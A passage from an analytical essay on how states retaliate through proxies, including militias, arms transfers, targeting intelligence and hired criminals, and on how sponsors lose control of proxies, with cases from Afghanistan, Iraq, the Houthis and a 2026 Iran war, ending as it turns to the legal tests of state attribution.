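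Volt Typhoon's network was active by February 2022, so the public accusation can't have prompted it either. Chinese officials may have known of American intrusions for years before they announced one, and each side may have entered the other's systems partly because it believed the other had done the same, but nothing published shows this. No one has produced a document that ties Chinese intrusions to a motive, as a 2013 NSA paper did for Iran's attacks on American banks. Beijing's recorded responses are protests and, after the seizures of October 2026, a call for dialogue "on an equal footing", as Global Times' *China rebuts US allegations of China-linked hacking activities* reported.

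The contractors could still matter in a future reprisal, because the access they sell can be used for sabotage as well as theft. A bureau could buy access to a water company's network from a freelancer and have its own officers carry out the sabotage. Investigators would probably find the freelancer's tools first and might mistake the attack for another speculative break-in that went wrong.

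## Arming militias and allied states to strike the attacker

If a militia or another state is already fighting the attacker, the injured state can retaliate by arming or training that party or giving it targeting information. The supplier doesn't need to give orders, because the recipient already wants to hit the same enemy, so it can often truthfully deny choosing a target, even if the strike would have failed without its help.

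### Weapons, intelligence and permission

Weapons such as missiles can be stored for years, and once the supplier hands them over, it usually can't decide who fires them or at what.

Targeting intelligence, such as a ship's position, goes out of date. A warship sailing at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour, so the recipient needs fresh data for each attack, and the supplier can stop sending it at any time. Intelligence also leaves no wreckage, so the victim usually learns that it was shared from its own spies and may not want to reveal how it knows.

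A supplier that has put conditions on its weapons can allow new strikes by lifting them. Western governments that armed Ukraine at first barred it from firing their weapons into Russia. At the end of May 2024, the United States and Germany relaxed the ban for the fighting around Kharkiv. Lifting a ban costs nothing and takes effect at once, but the supplier's role is hard to deny when the source of the weapons is well known.

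### American missiles and Iranian bombs

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the CIA armed the Afghan guerrillas, the mujahideen, through Pakistan. For several years it bought mainly Soviet-designed weapons from countries such as Egypt and China, so that captured arms wouldn't reveal American involvement. In 1986 it began to send Stingers, American-made shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. These exposed the American role, as some American officials had feared when they opposed sending them.

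Revenge was part of the motive. Charlie Wilson, the congressman who did most to fund the programme, said that America owed the Soviet Union for the Americans killed in Vietnam, where Moscow had armed the other side.

The guerrillas first shot down Soviet helicopters with Stingers in September 1986, and Soviet pilots began flying higher. It is much less clear whether the missiles ended the war. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, argued in 1999 that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had decided to withdraw before the missiles could have had much effect. Two months after the first shots, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the war should end within a year or two. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, and the CIA then spent years trying to buy back unused missiles.

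In Iraq after 2003, American troops faced roadside bombs that could pierce their vehicles' armour. US Central Command later counted 196 American deaths from these bombs between 2005 and 2011 and blamed Iran for supplying them to Iraqi Shia militias. Iran denied it. In February 2007 American officers in Baghdad displayed parts that they said came from Iran, but General Peter Pace, then the top US military officer, pointed out that Iranian parts didn't prove that Iran's government had sent them. Better evidence came a month later, when coalition forces captured Ali Musa Daqduq, a Hezbollah commander. The US military said he had been working with the Quds Force to train Iraqi fighters.

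The bombs Iran supplied to Iraqi militias were killing Americans by 2005, years before Stuxnet came to light, so they can't have begun as an answer to sabotage. Iran had a simpler reason to supply them, since a hostile army had just occupied the country next door. By June 2011, the deadliest month for American troops in Iraq in two years, Stuxnet and the killings of Iranian scientists could have added to the motive. But the Americans were due to leave that December under an agreement signed in 2008, and the militias wanted credit for driving them out.

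### Russia, China and the Houthis before 2026

On 5 June 2024 President Putin told foreign journalists that if Western countries supplied weapons for strikes on Russia, Russia could supply similar weapons to regions from which others could strike sensitive Western sites.

About two weeks earlier, Ukraine had used its own drones to damage a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that gives warning of nuclear missiles. That was an attack on strategic technology, but Putin's complaint was about Western weapons.

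The obvious candidates for Russian weapons were the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea since November 2023. CNN reported in August 2024 that Russia had been about to deliver missiles to them but pulled back after American and Saudi efforts to stop it. In October The Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had given the Houthis satellite data, through IRGC members in Yemen, for attacks on Western ships. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, Russia withheld missiles it couldn't have recovered but provided data it could later cut off. It would also have been aiding a campaign that began more than six months before Putin spoke.

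In April 2025 the State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang, of providing the Houthis with images for attacks on merchant and US naval ships. Chang Guang operates China's largest commercial satellite constellation. According to the Hudson Institute, the company reportedly continued after Washington raised the matter with Beijing. Chang Guang denied the accusation. It came during a tariff war, when Washington had reason to embarrass Beijing. No known attack on China explains the alleged help, and the company may just have been selling images.

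### What Iran's allies did in the 2026 war

Hezbollah fired on Israel within days of the first strikes on Iran on 28 February. On 2 March Lebanon's government outlawed the group's military activities and ordered it to surrender its weapons. By 6 March Israel was bombing Hezbollah's stronghold in southern Beirut.

The Iraqi militias had already attacked American forces in the region more than 160 times between October 2023 and early 2024. One of these attacks, a drone strike on Tower 22 in Jordan, killed three soldiers. On 28 March 2026 the Houthis' military spokesman, Yahya Saree, named Iraq alongside Lebanon and Palestine as one of the "resistance fronts" his movement was supporting. American prosecutors allege that one Iraqi militia, Kata'ib Hizballah, was also behind the attacks in Europe claimed by HAYI.

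The Houthis waited a month before entering the Iran war. On 28 March they fired a ballistic missile and reportedly a cruise missile at Israel, and claimed to have launched a drone towards the resort of Eilat, according to Long War Journal's *Yemen's Houthis enter Iran war with drone and missile attacks on Israel* (2026). Israel said it had stopped all three. The Houthis chose their target carefully, because they had agreed to stop attacking ships under the truce that followed the US bombing campaign against them from March to May 2025. As Time (2026) noted, the truce did not cover attacks on Israel.

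That caution ended in July, when the Houthis declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia. On 23 July they claimed strikes on two Saudi oil tankers. Ehab and Alashray (2026), in *Houthis claim attacks on Saudi tankers in Red Sea*, described this as a step towards a second hold on world oil supplies, coordinated with Iran's effort to control the Strait of Hormuz. Iran can threaten Hormuz from its own coast but needs the Houthis to threaten the Red Sea.

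As a result, the Houthis faced a new war with Saudi Arabia. In March, Chatham House's *What do Houthi attacks on Israel mean for the Iran war?* (2026) warned that attacks on Gulf states could end the truce that had held since 2022. In mid-November, a Saudi-led coalition bombed dozens of what it called missile stores and drone workshops. The Houthis said the raids killed at least 17 people, most of them at a sponge factory. The Houthis fired two cruise missiles at Riyadh, which Saudi air defences destroyed, according to WFTV's *Saudi-backed forces launch a major attack on Houthi rebels in Yemen* (2026). The fighting was still going on a week later.

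Long before the war, Iran had supplied its allies with much of what they fired during it. It could therefore widen the conflict without smuggling in new weapons under bombardment, but it had to rely on each ally's willingness to use the weapons already supplied.

### The drone at Akrotiri

On the night of 1 March, a drone hit RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus. Middle East Eye (2026) reported that it struck a hangar used by American U-2 spy planes without hurting anyone or damaging the equipment inside, while the military publisher Janes reported that it hit the edge of the runway. Further drones that week failed to reach the base, and a Greek fighter shot down two of them on 4 March, according to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI. The blog post *Beyond Israel*, by Luftlage, calls the Akrotiri attacks the first conventional military attack on a target in Europe by Iran's network of allies.

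Nobody claimed responsibility. The drone was an Iranian-designed Shahed type, but Britain's defence ministry said it had not come from Iran and suspected a militia in Lebanon or western Iraq. Cyprus traced the drones to Lebanon. On 8 March Lebanon's foreign minister, Youssef Raggi, blamed Hezbollah, a notable accusation from a Lebanese minister. He also had a motive, because he wanted Cyprus to distinguish the Lebanese state from Hezbollah, which Lebanon had just outlawed.

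Hezbollah is still the most likely culprit, and ECFR agrees. Nasrallah had threatened Cyprus in June 2024. But Long War Journal's *Cypriot, Lebanese officials blame Hezbollah for drone attacks on UK base* (2026) raises the possibility that Iranian officers launched the drone themselves from Lebanese soil. On 6 March the Israeli army said it had struck a headquarters in southern Beirut of the IRGC's Aerospace Force, the main operator of Shahed drones, so a Lebanese launch site doesn't show whether Hezbollah or Iran carried out the attack.

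John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, said the drone was probably fired before the prime minister announced that American forces could use British bases (Politis, 2026). If so, the attack wasn't a response to that announcement, though the spy planes or the British reinforcements already sent to the base may have prompted it. Britain then sent a destroyer and helicopters armed against drones, and asked Lebanon to prevent more attacks.

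### What Russia and China are reported to have given Iran

Iran also received such help in the 2026 war. On 6 March three officials told The Washington Post that Russia had been passing Iran the locations of American warships and aircraft since the fighting began. One of them thought the Russians were glad "to try to get some payback" for American help to Ukraine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia is providing Iran intelligence to target U.S. forces, officials say* (2026). The Kremlin declined to comment. Kim and Madhani (2026) reported much the same for the Associated Press in *Russia is sharing intelligence with Iran about U.S. military targets*.

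It is difficult to measure how much this helped Iran. Iran has only a handful of military-grade satellites, but analysts saw unusual precision in its strikes on radars and command posts. *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (Joja, 2026), a Middle East Institute memo, relays a Ukrainian claim that Russian satellites photographed bases at Diego Garcia, Incirlik in Turkey and Al Udeid in Qatar before Iran attacked them. Ukraine has an interest in linking the two wars, and Iran would probably have aimed at such well-known bases anyway. Images could show which aircraft were parked there, but they did little for Iran at Diego Garcia, where its attack seems to have failed.

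Russia reportedly sent equipment too. Joja lists parts for drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop, and writes that Iran passed the technology on to its own proxies. A militia could then hit an American base using Russian parts that had passed through two governments. Mediafax's *Cum a ajutat Rusia Iranul să-și consolideze arsenalul* describes leaked Russian documents about an earlier contract for 90 guided-missile launchers, with production scheduled from late 2024. The documents don't prove that the launchers reached Iran, and the contract is too old to be a response to the 2026 strikes.

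China's reported help came mostly through companies. Johnson, Andringa and colleagues reported in the Financial Times (*Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases*, 2026) that a Chinese firm had built and launched a satellite, then sold it to the IRGC in orbit, and that another Chinese firm gave the IRGC access to ground stations. Iran may have used the satellite for a strike on 14 March that damaged five American refuelling aircraft in Saudi Arabia. China's embassy in London denied the report.

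In May the State Department sanctioned Chang Guang and two other Chinese firms for helping Iran with satellite images. The case against one of them, MizarVision, may be the weakest. A person in China's defence industry told The Washington Post that the company ran AI analysis on publicly available Western images and had no live access to American sources, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

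Reports of Chinese weapons for Iran are also disputed. *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor security risks from China, collects these reports. NBC News reported in May that a Chinese-made shoulder-fired missile had probably brought down an American F-15 over Iran in April. In July Reuters reported that Iran expected to receive 300 to 400 such weapons through an intermediary in Hong Kong. Iran was paying $60 million to $70 million for them, or about $150,000 to $230,000 each, while a fighter costs tens of millions. China's embassy in Washington had said in April that China never armed any party to the conflict.

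By autumn, American intelligence agencies had assessed that China and Russia were supplying Iran with satellite images for targeting and components for weapons, according to Singh, Banco and Landay (2026), in *Trump says he does not believe China and Russia help Iran*. American officials attributed the precision of a July strike that killed three US soldiers in Jordan to Chinese images, but they didn't know whether the Chinese government had ordered the help or only tolerated it, according to Antena 3's *Trump refuză să creadă că Rusia și China au ajutat Iranul*.

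On 12 October President Trump wrote that he didn't believe Russia and China were helping Iran "at all". He may have meant it, but the denial also fits the pattern Carson found in the Korean War, when Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots. Trump had said in July that it would be "very bad for them" if Russia or China got involved, so agreeing with his own agencies that they were helping would have raised the question of what he meant to do about it. Unlike in Korea, the officials who knew were telling reporters.

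### Which transfers answered an attack on technology

Most of these transfers were responses to other wars, and often to other arms transfers. Wilson wanted to arm the Afghans because Moscow had armed North Vietnam. Russia responded to Washington's arming of Ukraine by threatening to arm others and, if the officials are right, by later helping Iran.

| Transfer | Likeliest motive | Link to an attack on strategic technology |
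|---|---|---|
| American Stingers to the mujahideen, from 1986 | The Soviet invasion, and revenge for Vietnam | None |
| Iranian bombs to Iraqi militias, 2005–2011 | The American occupation of Iraq | None at first, possible by 2011 |
| Russian data to the Houthis, 2024 | Western weapons for Ukraine | Weak: the damaged radar at Armavir |
| Chinese images to the Houthis, 2025 | Unclear, perhaps sales | None known |
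| Iranian missiles and drones that its allies fired in 2026 | Decades of rivalry with Israel, the United States and Saudi Arabia | Indirect: the war in which they fired them included strikes on nuclear sites |
| Russian data and drone parts to Iran, 2026 | American help to Ukraine | Weak: strikes near Bushehr, where Russia is building reactors |
| Chinese-made satellite and missiles to Iran | Sales, perhaps also a wish to weaken the United States | None known |

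The Houthis come closest to an exception. They entered the war one day after the attack on the heavy-water plant at Khondab, and Saree complained of "the targeting of infrastructure". But the conditions he had set the day before concerned the wars in the region, the blockade of Yemen and the Gaza ceasefire, and he did not mention nuclear sites in any of them.

### Cheap retaliation or a commitment

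Governments arm others partly because it seems cheaper than fighting. But the supplier may be drawn into the fighting because it can't let its client lose or its own advisers come under fire. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) set out both sides in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*.

The Cold War suggests that rival states can fight through proxies with little risk of open war, since the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars and never fought a declared war with each other. Denying involvement helped each side limit its aims. Kempkey and colleagues add that Russia's use of separatists in eastern Ukraine from 2014 did not lead to a confrontation with NATO comparable to the one that began after Russia sent in its own army in 2022.

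Those on the other side argue that the clean record reflects good crisis management, some of which barely succeeded. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defend an ally. In 24 of them, the commitment failed to stop an adversary from escalating. That figure covers public commitments, though, which a supplier that denies its involvement has not made.

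The fact that no proxy war became a war between the superpowers rules out a large risk of escalation but hardly distinguishes a small risk from zero. Suppose there were 40 such wars, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war. The chance of seeing none would be 0.97^40, or about 30 per cent. Even at 7 per cent per war, it would be about 5 per cent.

It also describes two nuclear powers that feared each other. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and decades of arming others did not keep it from being bombed in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear how much its support for militias contributed to the decision to attack.

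A supplier that stays out of the fighting can still be harmed by it. Chinese imports of Iranian oil fell from about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025 to 534,000 in the first weeks of August 2026, as the war disrupted shipping and the United States tightened its restrictions. In July an Iranian strike badly damaged a Chinese company's building in Kuwait. China also had to negotiate directly with the Houthis to get its tankers past Yemen, although the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang had allegedly helped them aim their attacks.

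How far a supplier commits itself depends largely on whether it can withdraw its help. Russia could stop sending Iran satellite data in a day, and its own troops aren't in the war, so its help looks more like low-risk retaliation than a commitment. Iran can't recall the missiles it gave the Houthis. If Saudi Arabia starts to defeat the Houthis, Iran will have to choose between sending more weapons and losing its only means of threatening the Red Sea.

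## How sponsors lose control of their proxies

A sponsor that can't take back its missiles depends on its proxy's judgement about when to fire them. Employers and insurers face a similar difficulty, which economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the sponsor) engages an agent (the proxy) to act for it, but the agent has its own aims and knows more about its own conduct than the principal does. The gap between what the sponsor wants and what the proxy does is called agency slack.

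In *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, Salehyan (2010) applied this idea to states that arm rebels. A sponsor can choose badly because it rarely knows how competent or loyal a group is. The group may then avoid fighting, spend the money on itself, provoke an enemy the sponsor wanted to leave alone, or turn on the sponsor. In the 1960s Jordan hosted Palestinian guerrillas who raided Israel without permission, drew Israeli reprisals onto Jordan and began collecting their own taxes there. Jordan's army moved to expel them in September 1970, after one faction landed hijacked airliners in the country. Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila seize power in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, but he then expelled Rwanda's advisers and armed its enemies.

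States evidently accept these risks. In the data Salehyan used, 134 of the 285 rebel groups active since 1945 had a widely acknowledged foreign backer, and another 30 allegedly had one.

### What control costs in deniability

A sponsor can screen groups before it backs them, watch what they do and threaten to abandon them if they disobey. But all of this requires contact, which leaves evidence. The suspects in North Macedonia who reportedly travelled to Iran for instructions could get a proper briefing, but they left a travel record. An adviser who lives with a militia can see what it is doing, but the enemy may capture him, as coalition forces captured Hezbollah's Ali Musa Daqduq in Iraq.

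Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* sorts states' relationships with hackers by how closely the state supervises them. According to *Projecting Power*, Mannan's (2020) review of the book, the United States supervises its contractors closely by vetting their staff, having some of them work in government buildings and penalising breaches. Maurer calls this delegation and thinks states should aim for it because it makes rogue attacks less likely. Under what he calls orchestration, the state supports groups that already share its goals and relies more on those goals than on supervision. A third type, toleration, involves even less supervision.

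Close supervision suits a government that doesn't mind people knowing whom it employs. A sponsor that wants deniability has a harder choice, because close supervision keeps hackers in line but also makes their employer look like part of the government. Mannan describes a North Korean company that, according to an American criminal complaint, employed hackers while also selling ordinary software. A manager oversaw the staff, and a separate political attaché watched them.

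Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), describe two dangers for sponsors of hackers. A proxy may turn the tools it receives against the sponsor, which they call the Promethean dilemma. It may also have wider aims or fewer scruples than the sponsor, and so start a crisis the sponsor didn't want.

Intermediaries make the trade-off between control and deniability steeper. Suppose each person in a chain passes an order on correctly nine times out of ten, and investigators have an even chance of tracing each link to the one above it.

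| Links between sponsor and attacker | Chance the order arrives intact | Chance investigators reach the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 4 | 66% | 6% |

In an invented example, adding a second link to a chain of go-betweens lowers accuracy by nine points and the risk of exposure by 25. Adding a fourth lowers accuracy by seven points and the risk by only six. The numbers are made up, but in any chain like this, another go-between soon adds more confusion than cover. The example also understates the sponsor's risk, because each extra person is another possible witness. In 2011, for example, the supposed cartel member whom Mansour Arbabsiar approached was an informant.

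### Going too far: Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by a militia in Iraq hit the living quarters of Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq, an umbrella name for several militias, claimed the attack. The Pentagon's early evidence pointed to one of them, Kata'ib Hizballah.

American officials differed over Iran's role. PBS reported that the administration believed Tehran was behind the strike, but a defence official said there was no evidence yet that Iran had directed it, according to AllSides' *U.S. Failed to Stop Attack in Jordan After Mix-Up Over Drone Identity* (2024). Officials citing US intelligence told CNN that the attack had surprised Tehran and worried its political leaders, but they wouldn't describe the intelligence (Bertrand and Lillis, *US sees signs Iran is worried about escalating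 proxy attacks*).

Even if the surprise was real, the militia had not necessarily disobeyed. The militias' 160 or so earlier attacks since October 2023 had killed no American troops. The drone got through partly because it arrived as an American drone was returning to base, and the defenders confused the two. Jonathan Lord, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the attack differed from the earlier ones mainly in its result. If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of killing an American, 160 of them would have an 80 per cent chance of killing at least one. Iran may not have wanted those deaths on that day, but it had armed the militias throughout a campaign that was likely to kill someone eventually.

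Iranian and Iraqi sources told Reuters that Esmail Qaani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, met militia leaders at Baghdad airport on 29 January and told them to lie low. Kata'ib Hizballah suspended its attacks the next day, but a smaller militia, Nujaba, refused at first. Attacks fell from more than 20 in the two weeks before Qaani's visit to none in the weeks after 4 February, according to Iran International's *Iran Convinced Proxies In Iraq To Stop Attacks, Report Claims*.

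CENTCOM (2024) announced that American aircraft hit more than 85 Quds Force and militia targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. They hit nothing inside Iran. Five days later another strike killed a Kata'ib Hizballah commander in Baghdad. The bombing may have helped keep the militias quiet, but Kata'ib Hizballah had announced before the bombing began that it was suspending attacks.

President Biden held Iran responsible for supplying the weapons. That December the Justice Department's *Founder of Iranian Company Arrested for Providing Material Support* alleged that the drone was an Iranian Shahed and that its navigation system came from a company that sold almost all of its navigation systems to the IRGC. Even if proven, these allegations against the company's founder would show that Iran supplied the drone, not that it ordered the attack.

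Even a proxy that its sponsor merely tolerates can go too far, as DarkSide apparently did when its ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down.

### Misusing the weapon: flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. Russia was supporting separatists there while denying that its forces were involved. A Dutch-led investigation found that the launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade and went back to Russia soon after the attack. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence, two Russians and a pro-Russian Ukrainian, and acquitted a fourth. Russia denies any part in the attack and has blamed Ukraine.

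In the summer of 2014, Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine were shooting down Ukrainian military aircraft. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2025 that whoever fired the missile that hit Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military target. Nothing suggests that Moscow wanted to kill its passengers, most of whom were Dutch.

It is less certain that a proxy made the mistake, because investigators have not publicly named the crew, who may have been Russian soldiers. Either way, Russia let a weapon that could reach airliners into a war zone that airliners were still crossing. The Buk launcher also made Russia's denial harder to believe than a rifle would have, because only the Russian and Ukrainian armies could plausibly have supplied it.

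### Incompetence and hired recruits

A sponsor that never meets its recruits can't screen them. The IISS found that the criminals Iran hired in Europe often lacked commitment and worked carelessly, and that in some cases police used their phones to identify wider networks, according to The National. The criminals' explosive devices were also cruder than those investigators linked to Russia, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Laurence Taylor, the British counter-terrorism chief, said some recruits were "neither serious nor particularly intelligent". Trained operatives also make mistakes. In 2012, the Quds Force's own men accidentally blew the roof off their rented house in Bangkok.

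How much a proxy's incompetence hurts its sponsor depends on what the sponsor wants. A scorched synagogue door can frighten a community as well as a professional bombing, for far less money. But an amateur arsonist may kill people whom the sponsor meant only to frighten, and the deaths may provoke a response from a government that would have tolerated a series of small fires.

### Refusing to stop, or to start

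By early 2024 American officials thought that Iran had less operational control over the Houthis than over its other allies. Bertrand and Lillis reported signs that Tehran worried about a backlash from China and India. Houthi attacks on ships in the Red Sea had led two Chinese state-owned shipping companies to divert dozens of vessels, and India had sent warships to the region. The Houthis kept firing despite American and British air strikes and an appeal from Beijing.

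There is little evidence that Iran tried hard to stop the Houthis, although they look like a proxy that wouldn't stop. In the same months, Iran gave them weapons and equipment for monitoring ships. American intelligence described Iran as nervous about their choice of targets, which is compatible with wanting them to continue more selectively.

Salehyan suggests that a sponsor should give rebels enough to survive but not enough to win, so that they keep needing it. By 2024 Iran had probably given the Houthis more than that, since they governed much of Yemen and had a stock of missiles. A sponsor's threat to abandon a proxy is also weaker when the proxy has other patrons. Angola's UNITA rebels had help from both the United States and South Africa, and the Houthis reportedly began receiving Russian targeting data in 2024.

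A proxy's freedom to act on its own can also keep it out of a war its sponsor wants it to join. The Houthis did not join the 2026 war in its first month, though Iran may have wanted them to.

### The ceasefire of April 2026

The 2026 attacks in Europe are a test of how far Iran controls the people it hires. Attacks fell sharply after April, which the IISS links to both the ceasefire and police action. If the ceasefire was the main cause, Iran was able to stop the attacks. A fall caused mainly by police action would show little about Iran's control.

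Exact dates would help show whether an order from Tehran or arrests reduced the attacks. An order should have reduced them in every country at about the same time, allowing a week or two for plots already in motion, while arrests should have reduced them country by country, wherever police had made raids. The published totals combine March and April, so they can't show which pattern occurred. The late-April stabbing in Golders Green came after the ceasefire, but it is unclear whether anyone in Iran was involved.

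The claims of HAYI, the front group, would be even better evidence of whether orders or arrests stopped the attacks, because European police could arrest arsonists but couldn't stop someone in the Middle East from posting a video. If HAYI stopped making even false claims soon after 8 April, someone probably told it to. If it kept inventing attacks as the real ones stopped, the arrests look like the better explanation.

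The later figures fit neither explanation well. The United States struck Iran again in late June and the fighting resumed in July, yet the IISS recorded no second wave in Europe by September. If attacks simply followed the war, they should have risen again. But if police had crippled the networks, attacks should have fallen below their pre-war rate of about one a month, or five in five months. There were eight. At the pre-war rate, chance would produce eight or more about one time in eight, so the channel was working roughly as it had before the war.

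Attacks on dissidents and other individuals also continued at a steady pace, which suggests that Iran could still find attackers. But in Levitt's data, criminals took part in few of the plots against dissidents, so raids on gangs might not have affected that campaign.

The most plausible reading is that Iran chose to launch the spring wave and later chose not to repeat it, with the arrests making a repeat harder. Intercepted orders to stop, or confessions from the handlers, could confirm this. Al-Saadi's trial in New York may produce such evidence, since prosecutors say he helped plan the attacks.

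El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports that the IISS also considers a future in which Tehran stops giving orders but the people it has recruited carry on. *Iran’s terror-for-hire networks carry out attacks across Europe* (2026), from the research group ISD, quotes ISD analyst Moustafa Ayad telling The Washington Times that the "networks are still there". But recruits who attack for a fee have no reason to continue once nobody pays them. Attackers who believe in the cause are more likely to carry on, and so are gangs that find another customer.

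### More than one Iran

A regional intelligence officer told Michalopoulos that Iran has no unified intelligence service but "overlapping responsibilities and competing power centres", so the account above simplifies by treating Iran as a single sponsor. The IISS names the Quds Force and the MOIS as the main directors of operations in Europe. The Quds Force is part of the IRGC and answers to the supreme leader, while the minister who runs the MOIS sits in the president's cabinet.

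Salehyan distinguishes a collective principal, whose members must agree before they instruct an agent, from multiple principals, who each deal with the agent separately. Iran has features of both. Its services mostly keep separate proxies, with the trafficker Naji Sharifi Zindashti working for the MOIS and Kata'ib Hizballah for the Quds Force. But Zindashti also reportedly recruited for the plot in Greece and North Macedonia. If the officer is right that the IRGC was behind it, Zindashti had two employers and could have played one against the other.

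The lack of coordination may explain some badly timed operations. Police foiled the MOIS-linked plan to bomb the rally near Paris in the summer of 2018, just as President Hassan Rouhani was travelling to Switzerland and Austria to save the nuclear agreement. The ministry may have acted without telling him, or Iran's leaders may have decided that they could kill exiles while seeking Europe's support. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

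The Iraqi militias also have divided loyalties. Many belong to the Popular Mobilisation Forces, formally part of Iraq's armed forces, but pledged allegiance to Iran's supreme leader, according to ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague. Their ties to Iran depended on individuals too. US intelligence officials think Tehran's hold on its allies has weakened since Qassem Soleimani was killed in 2020, the Stimson Center reports. Khamenei, the supreme leader to whom the militias had pledged allegiance, was killed in 2026.

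When a sponsor is divided, its officials can issue a false denial that they believe is true. When Iran's foreign ministry denied any role in the Tower 22 attack, its spokesman may not have known what the Quds Force knew. The American finding that Iran's political leaders were surprised doesn't show what the Quds Force knew either.

### Loss of control as a convenient story

A sponsor has a reason to say that its proxies act alone, and the victim may have a reason to agree. Any sign that Iran had ordered the attacks would have made American retaliation against Iran more likely, according to the news article *US intelligence officials estimate Tehran does not have full control*. The Biden administration didn't want a war with Iran, so its intelligence officials' finding that Iran was not commanding the attacks suited its policy. The finding may still be right, but both governments benefited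 from it despite their opposed interests. Kempkey and colleagues count agency slack among the things that helped the superpowers avoid war during the Cold War.

Critics rejected the story. A former US official told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, that the IRGC had "near full control" of the Iraqi militias, including over whether to attack Americans. But Norman Roule, who managed American intelligence on Iran, argued in Michigan Public's *The U.S. is demanding Iran rein in its proxy groups* (2024) that Iran isn't trying to control the groups. If he is right, what looks like lost control is closer to Maurer's orchestration, with Iran backing groups that want to hit the same enemies, leaving the details to them and accepting the results.

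Analysts can still look for signs that a sponsor has really lost control of a proxy and is not just pretending. The table compares these signs with what is known about Iran and Tower 22.

| What to look at | Real loss of control | Pretended loss | Iran and Tower 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reaction | Alarm | Satisfaction | Alarm, according to US officials |
| What the sponsor does to the proxy | Cuts supplies, arrests or expels people | Nothing that hurts it | A warning, but no known cut in supplies |
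| Response to an order to stop | The proxy refuses or bargains | The proxy stops quickly | Most groups stopped; Nujaba held out at first |
| When the sponsor objects | Before the proxy causes a crisis | Only once there is a price to pay | No known public objection before the deaths |

The most convincing sign that a sponsor has lost control of a proxy is that it punishes the proxy even though doing so hurts the sponsor. Jordan fought a war against the guerrillas it had sheltered, and in January 2009 Rwanda arrested Laurent Nkunda, a Congolese rebel leader it had backed, after reports of extensive abuses by his forces. Kata'ib Hizballah received no comparable punishment. When it suspended its attacks, it said Iran had repeatedly opposed its escalation, but it would have said the same if it were protecting Iran from retaliation.

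Iran seems to have lost control of the outcome of the 28 January 2024 attack, but not of the campaign. It probably didn't choose the target, and the deaths seem to have alarmed it. But Kata'ib Hizballah stopped its attacks within a day of Qaani's visit, and a senior militia commander told Reuters that nobody but Qaani could have persuaded the group. With that much influence, Iran could have sought a pause during the previous 160 attacks.

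Claiming to have lost control of a proxy also weakens the sponsor's bargaining position because, as Salehyan points out, an enemy has no reason to make concessions to a state that can't call off the violence. A sponsor therefore wants to look powerless when its enemy is deciding whom to bomb, but in command when it is seeking concessions. In January 2024 Iran did both on the same day. According to Arab News' *Iraqi armed groups dial down US attacks on request of Iran commander* (2024), its foreign ministry denied any involvement in the attack while Qaani was in Baghdad arranging the pause, which let Iraq and the United States resume talks on the future of American troops in Iraq.

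## The legal tests for tying a proxy's attack to a state

Iran's foreign ministry may have denied the Tower 22 attack in good faith, but international law does not excuse a state because one ministry did not know what another service had done. A state answers for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, included this rule in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Spain defended the rule in 1898 on the ground that, without it, hardly anyone could prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

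If Quds Force officers plant a bomb, investigators only have to show who the officers work for. A proxy's attack is harder to tie to a state because states generally aren't legally responsible for what private people do.

### Instructions and later approval

Under Article 8, the main exception, a private group's act counts as the state's own if the group was following the state's instructions or acting under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular act that broke the law. When a proxy does more than the state asked, the test in the commentary that the United Nations publishes with the articles is whether the extra act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If a state officer pays a gang to burn a synagogue at night and a caretaker dies in the fire, the state is responsible for the death because it was incidental to the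 arson. The state would not be responsible if the gang also robbed a jeweller on the way home.

Article 11 covers a state that adopts an attack afterwards. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, held that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and other authorities had kept it going.

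A state adopts an act only if it clearly accepts the act as its own, which a state that wants deniability avoids doing. Praise alone is not enough. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied her government's complicity. The commentary suggests that Israel may have adopted the capture anyway, since it later tried Eichmann. A sponsor that only hints at its role, as Iranian officials have done, gives a court much less evidence of adoption.

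### Effective control and overall control

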